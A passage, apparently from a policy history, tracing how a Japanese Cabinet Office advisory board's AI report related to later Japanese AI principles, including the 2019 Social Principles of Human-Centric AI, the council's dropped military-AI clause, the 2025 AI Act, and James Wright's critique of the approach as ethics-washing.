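Keidanren's task force on AI use had just started when its head, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, described it in May 2018. Its three themes were AI's effects on society, AI as a public good, and industrial competitiveness. Kitano thought principles would be pointless if Japanese companies ended up using American or Chinese platforms, and compared Japan's position to losing 5–0 in the away leg of a football match. The task force wanted to know what safeguards would let companies introduce AI as quickly as possible. The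 board had also preferred guiding AI's development to slowing it, but gave much more consideration to people who might not want AI at all.

### Shared members and rival ministries

Many of these efforts involved the same people. Five of the board's twelve members, Ema, Matsuo, Ouchi, Shimpo and Suzuki, also sat on MIC's bodies. Yanagawa had presented to MIC's 2016 conference. Several members of JSAI's ethics committee also worked on MIC's principles. Officials attended each other's meetings too. Hideo Fuseda of the board's secretariat was an observer at MIC's first conference, and Fukuda represented MIC at the board's last meeting. Wright suggests that Japan had relatively few experts on these questions.

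The overlap between the groups helped ideas spread from one to another. In 2016 Ouchi told MIC's conference that labour law assumes workers depend on an employer, and would need fundamental revision as more people became self-employed. The same point later appeared in the board's report. Because of the overlap, agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

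The ministries held shared meetings but may also have competed for control of AI. One of three committee members Wright interviewed in 2021 described a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own it. The interviewee said that AI would belong to the economy ministry as an industry or to the education ministry as a technology, so MIC stressed networks and spoke of an "AI network society" to claim the subject for itself.

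This is one unnamed person's account. Another interviewee traced the same phrase to a Japanese way of thinking in which people and AI are interdependent. MIC's stated reason was that connected systems have larger effects, which spread at once over any distance. Its 2016 conference began under a name about "intelligent" information technology and put AI networking in its title only at the second meeting, which would fit a ministry staking a claim. But MIC was responsible for telecommunications, so it would probably have approached AI through networks even without rivals. The three ministries had also set up a joint council on AI research and industry in April 2016, though they could still have competed elsewhere.

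### Employment, education and public attitudes

Like the board, MIC discussed work and schools. Its 2016 report has sections on employment, training and safety nets, and calls for a fundamental review of education so that people learn skills AI cannot replace. The report also discusses a possible society in which machines make the goods and people spend their time on philosophy and politics, like the ancient Greeks. MIC's later conference also used scenarios to study benefits and risks in different sectors.

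The board's contribution was to consider employment, education and public attitudes together with law and ethics. MIC treated employment and education mainly as consequences of AI networking, and wrote its principles for developers. JSAI and MIC asked the public to comment on drafts, whereas the museum sessions at Miraikan began with visitors' hopes and fears.

The board's report offered a list of questions, which other organisations could not adopt. By contrast, a government could accept MIC's principles or propose an amendment, and JSAI could ask its members to follow its nine articles. In May 2018 the Cabinet Office convened a council to write national AI principles. An official summarised the board's report at the first meeting, but the council's terms of reference named the work of MIC, JSAI and Keidanren as the models to consult.

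## What later Japanese AI policy took from the report

Before the report was finished, the science and technology minister, Yosuke Tsuruho, opened the board's last meeting, on 20 January 2017, by promising that the board's results would go into the government's 2017 science and innovation strategy and lead to detailed work in the ministries, according to the Cabinet Office. The promise is good evidence of the Cabinet Office's intentions, but it doesn't show what any ministry did. The same part of the Cabinet Office ran the board and prepared the strategy, so even a passage on AI and society in the strategy would be weak evidence that the report had influence elsewhere.

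The secretariat had already begun presenting the board's work to foreign audiences. In autumn 2016 Harayama described it to ministers from several countries at the STS Forum, a science policy conference in Kyoto. A symposium with the French embassy followed, and at the end of the year Harayama and a secretariat fellow spoke at a Royal Society workshop in London. In early January 2017 the secretariat sent embassies in Tokyo an English version of the previous meeting's papers, including the case table. Hideo Fuseda of the secretariat told the board that foreign interest was high and enquiries kept coming.

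All these audiences saw unfinished work, and Fuseda did not mention any government that had used it. MIC had a more direct route abroad through a forum it held with the OECD in November 2016, where Japanese speakers presented ideas for AI development guidelines and the OECD agreed to take the subject further.

### The Principles Council

The council that wrote Japan's national AI principles first met on 8 May 2018, little more than a year after the Cabinet Office board reported. Its task was to produce a text that Japan could put to the G7 and the OECD. The secretariat presented the board's report first among the domestic efforts and said it hoped to reflect all of them in the council's discussions. But the terms of reference left out the board's report and named only the MIC, JSAI and Keidanren texts as models, even though Keidanren had not yet written its principles.

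The people who led the work on those three texts all attended the meeting. Osamu Sudo, who chaired MIC's conference, also chaired the council. Hiroaki Kitano of Keidanren's task force was vice-chair, and Matsuo attended as head of both JSAI's ethics committee and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Harayama was not on the attendance list. Two of the board's twelve members, Matsuo and Ema, sat on the council, and Matsuo presented JSAI's guidelines. Two Cabinet Office officials, Yoshio Yamawaki and Hideo Shindo, attended both the board's last meeting and the council's first.

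The council gave business a much larger role than the board had. The nineteen members on the first attendance list included people from Yahoo Japan, Toyota, Hitachi and the insurer Sompo. The Japan Medical Association and a volunteer group that helps older and disabled people use technology also had seats. Several members agreed with Kitano that principles mattered little unless Japanese companies could compete, but Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thought a text meant for the world should not be about whether Japan was winning.

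No member named the board's report in the discussion, but one of Hori's comments applied to it. Hori said the ministries' reports were already becoming dated in places. They recommended teaching abilities that only humans have, as the board had, but the list of those abilities kept changing. Hori wanted a standing arrangement for dealing with surprises, which is similar to the board's advice to keep reviewing the subject.

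The name "human-centric AI" also came from outside the board's report. According to the Cabinet Office, the secretariat linked it to a declaration by G7 ministers in September 2017, six months after the report. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan wanted to drop the phrase, arguing that anything artificial is made by people and so already centres on them. Sudo and Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN replied that Europeans and Americans thought of AI as a tool and would find the phrase natural. The idea was older in Japan, where Harayama and others had already described Society 5.0 as centred on people.

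### The seven principles and the six sets of issues

The Government of Japan adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019. The document begins with three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then describes an "AI-Ready Society", one that has changed its education, industries and institutions so that it can benefit fully from AI, before setting out the seven principles.

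| Social Principle | Related matter in the board's report | What the council added |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Balance of human and machine judgement, hidden influence, dependence, the AI divide | Human rights under the Constitution and international standards |
| Education and literacy | Understanding AI's strengths and limits, a new curriculum | Basic AI, mathematics and data science for everyone |
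| Privacy | Balance between using and protecting data | A warning that AI can infer people's politics, finances and tastes |
| Security | Security research, avoiding dependence on one approach | Risk management across society |
| Fair competition | Little, apart from Japanese companies' competitiveness | Limits on countries and companies that dominate AI resources |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Discrimination, explainable systems, labels for AI | Equal treatment whatever a person's race, gender, age or beliefs |
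| Innovation | Basic research, open data, work across disciplines | Regulatory reform and methods for testing AI |

Some of the matches between the report and later policy are close. The board did not want Japanese research to depend on machine learning alone, and under the security principle, society should avoid relying on one or a few types of AI. The warning about inference covers the profiling that Shimpo had tried to add to the board's privacy heading.

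Fair competition is the clearest addition in the later policy. In November 2018 Kitano defended its reference to national sovereignty. He said that several decades earlier, large grain traders had satellite data on harvests in Africa and South America that the countries themselves lacked, and used it to buy the crops cheaply. Kitano feared that AI could give foreign companies or governments the same advantage over a country's main industries. Hori wanted to keep the wording as a quiet message to China.

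The principles leave out other parts of the board's report, including who owns works made with AI and the problem of workers losing their jobs while employers cannot find staff. On employment, they mainly call for flexible work and an open labour market. The board also wanted people to be free to choose whether to use AI, while under the human-centric principle people decide *how* to use it.

The council also left out insurance, after an argument much like the one between Arai and Hayashi in 2017. Nakagawa told the council in November that the draft did not mention insurance, although any practical scheme for compensating victims would need it. Susumu Hirano, a specialist in product liability, accepted insurance as a way of helping victims but objected to holding a blameless manufacturer liable so that a policy would pay. Hirano advised leaving the details for later because no country had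 settled them. The final text makes the people who develop, supply and use AI share responsibility according to the nature of the problem.

The board had written about "AI technologies", but the council applied its principles more broadly, to "highly complex information systems in general". Kitano explained in December that AI is usually one part of a larger system, and that a narrow definition would let people avoid the principles by arguing that their system was not AI.

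### Why the similarities prove little

By 2018 almost everyone writing about AI ethics mentioned privacy, security and transparency. MIC's draft principles already covered all three, and the European Union and the OECD were preparing their own texts at the same time as the council. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, James Wright reports that a council member told him the group had compared and combined existing international principles. Similarities between the advisory board's report and the council's principles could therefore come from the same international debate, even if the council never used the report.

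Education is the principle most likely to have come from the board, which had made it one of its six viewpoints, while MIC's and JSAI's lists had no separate principle for it. But at the council's first meeting, Ataka proposed that everyone learn the basics of data and AI, with practical work from primary school. The final education principle is closer to that proposal than to the board's search for what machines cannot do.

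The council's minutes, published by the Cabinet Office, are an example of better evidence for where a text's wording came from, because they record the objection, the proposed wording and the speaker's name. The November draft said that people should make their own judgement on AI's suggestions. Kitano pointed out that a self-driving car would be dangerous if a person had to approve every turn of the wheel. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks suggested writing about the *use* of AI instead, and the final text says that people must judge for themselves how to use it.

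No such record connects the board to the Social Principles, whose footnotes cite a European Commission expert group, a Stanford University study and a book by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, but not the board. The board probably had some influence through Matsuo, Ema and the officials who had worked with it, and through the summary at the first meeting, but it is impossible to say how much. MIC's conference, which had the same chair as the council, is a more likely source for most of what the two texts have in common.

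### The dropped principle on military AI

The council discussed military uses of AI, which the board had left out. In May 2018 Ataka proposed a ban in principle on using AI in weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. In November Noriko Kondo, who represented the group for older users, asked whether the text could express the hope for a peaceful society without war.

By then Ataka opposed including the clause. Ataka argued that countries that wanted to attack would do so whatever Japan wrote, and that the clause would only restrict Japan. Sudo mentioned that China and France had openly made military AI a priority, and agreed that caution was necessary. Kondo called this a very male way of thinking and hoped that a new technology might open up other possibilities. Nakagawa added that an international engineering body had found consensus on only one point, that people must not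 build weapons they cannot control.

Kitano objected on different grounds, finding it hard to refute some specialists' argument that AI made weapons more accurate and so reduced harm to civilians. There were also other forums for disarmament. Sudo left the matter open but explained that Japan needed a text the G20 could accept, and that including an item without agreement would put this at risk. Ema, who had pressed the board on dual use, attended the meeting, but the minutes record no comment from her.

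A council member whom Wright interviewed gave a similar account in 2021. According to this member, the council considered a "uniquely Japanese" principle based on Article Nine of the Constitution, in which Japan renounces war. It would have prohibited developing or using AI for military purposes. Most members hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the council dropped the idea so that other countries, including the United States and China, could accept the principles.

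The minutes support this explanation of the decision, though nobody in the November exchange mentioned Article Nine. Unlike the board, Sudo's council discussed the subject, but left it out largely for diplomatic reasons.

### From the 2019 strategy to the AI Basic Plan

In June 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles as part of its AI Strategy 2019. The strategy described Japan as having fallen behind while the United States and China competed. It set goals for training people, applying AI in industry, building a diverse and sustainable society, and leading international research networks. The government would remove legal and administrative obstacles, and companies would follow the principles voluntarily. Any influence the board had on the strategy through the principles was indirect.

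The council decided on voluntary principles before it finished its work. In November 2018, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported on its front page that Japan would require companies to explain their AI and would prepare legislation. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), Sudo told the council in December that neither the government nor the council's chairs intended this. The aim was a non-binding text that encouraged good practice, and Sudo preferred another newspaper's headline, which put the use of AI ahead of regulation.

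The economy ministry developed this approach further in reports from 2019 and 2021, arguing that government should set goals such as privacy and fair competition and adjust how it pursues them as technology changes, instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. This resembles the board's advice to keep reviewing AI, but Maruyama's request to the Principles Council for "agile" governance in November 2018 is again a closer source.

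In April 2024 MIC and the economy ministry issued joint AI Guidelines for Business, which combined MIC's guidelines for developers and users with the economy ministry's advice on putting the 2019 Social Principles into practice. The ministries kept the three values from the Social Principles, placed "human-centric" first among ten shared principles, and presented the Social Principles as part of the effort to build Society 5.0. The board's report was not among the earlier guidelines that the ministries said they were merging.

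Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The AI Act created a headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it imposes no fines. It deals mainly with research, wider use and competitiveness, along with transparency and international cooperation. The government adopted an AI Basic Plan under the act in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Human-centricity has lasted longer as a principle for guidance than as a legal duty, and Society 5.0 has lasted as a name for the future the government wants.

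The act's term "AI-related technologies" (人工知能関連技術) need not have come from the board, which used the similar term "AI technologies". The Diet had already defined "AI-related technologies" in a law on the use of public and private data in December 2016, three months before the board reported.

Several members later held prominent public positions. Matsuo became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council in 2023, and Ema joined it as a member. Wakatabe was deputy governor of the Bank of Japan from 2018 to 2023. Matsuo and Ema could apply what they had learned on the board directly to later AI policy. But both had also worked with JSAI, MIC and the Principles Council by then, so their appointments are stronger evidence of the small number of Japanese experts than of the report's influence.

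### Wright's criticism of the ELSI approach

Wright argues that Japanese AI ethics from 2014 to 2023 amounted to ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to avoid real change or regulation. Much of the criticism concerns how Japan handles ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). Wright writes that Japanese researchers and officials address these issues after engineers and government have decided what to build. Social scientists then help the public accept the technology, but have little say in whether it should exist or what form it should take. Many European and North American researchers have moved to approaches that bring these issues into research from the start.

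Wright draws this argument from a 2021 article by Koichi Mikami, Ema and two colleagues, so one of the board's members had helped write a critique of the approach the board had used. Wright also cites Ema's finding that only 13.8 per cent of the people who created the Social Principles were women, although the text calls for cooperation across gender and other boundaries.

Wright criticises the whole programme, from JSAI's guidelines to Society 5.0. The board appears in one sentence of the main account and in a footnote, where Wright compares its expectation of "a new sense of ethics" with similar promises about the information society in 1972. Wright does not examine the board's six sets of issues or its members' disagreements.

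Part of the criticism still applies to the board. The government had chosen AI as a means of building Society 5.0 before the members met. They aimed to guide AI rather than slow it down, which leaves room to change how people develop and use it but assumes that development will continue. Easing people's concerns to gain greater benefits is also close to what Wright describes.

The board's remit covered existing and near-term technology, so the criticism that Japanese officials push ethical risks into the distant future applies less to it. Hashimoto asked for social scientists to help with explanations, and the board asked for ways to delete personal data. Requests like these would also have affected how engineers design AI. Wright's objection applies more strongly to the Social Principles, in which the government asks society to become ready for AI.
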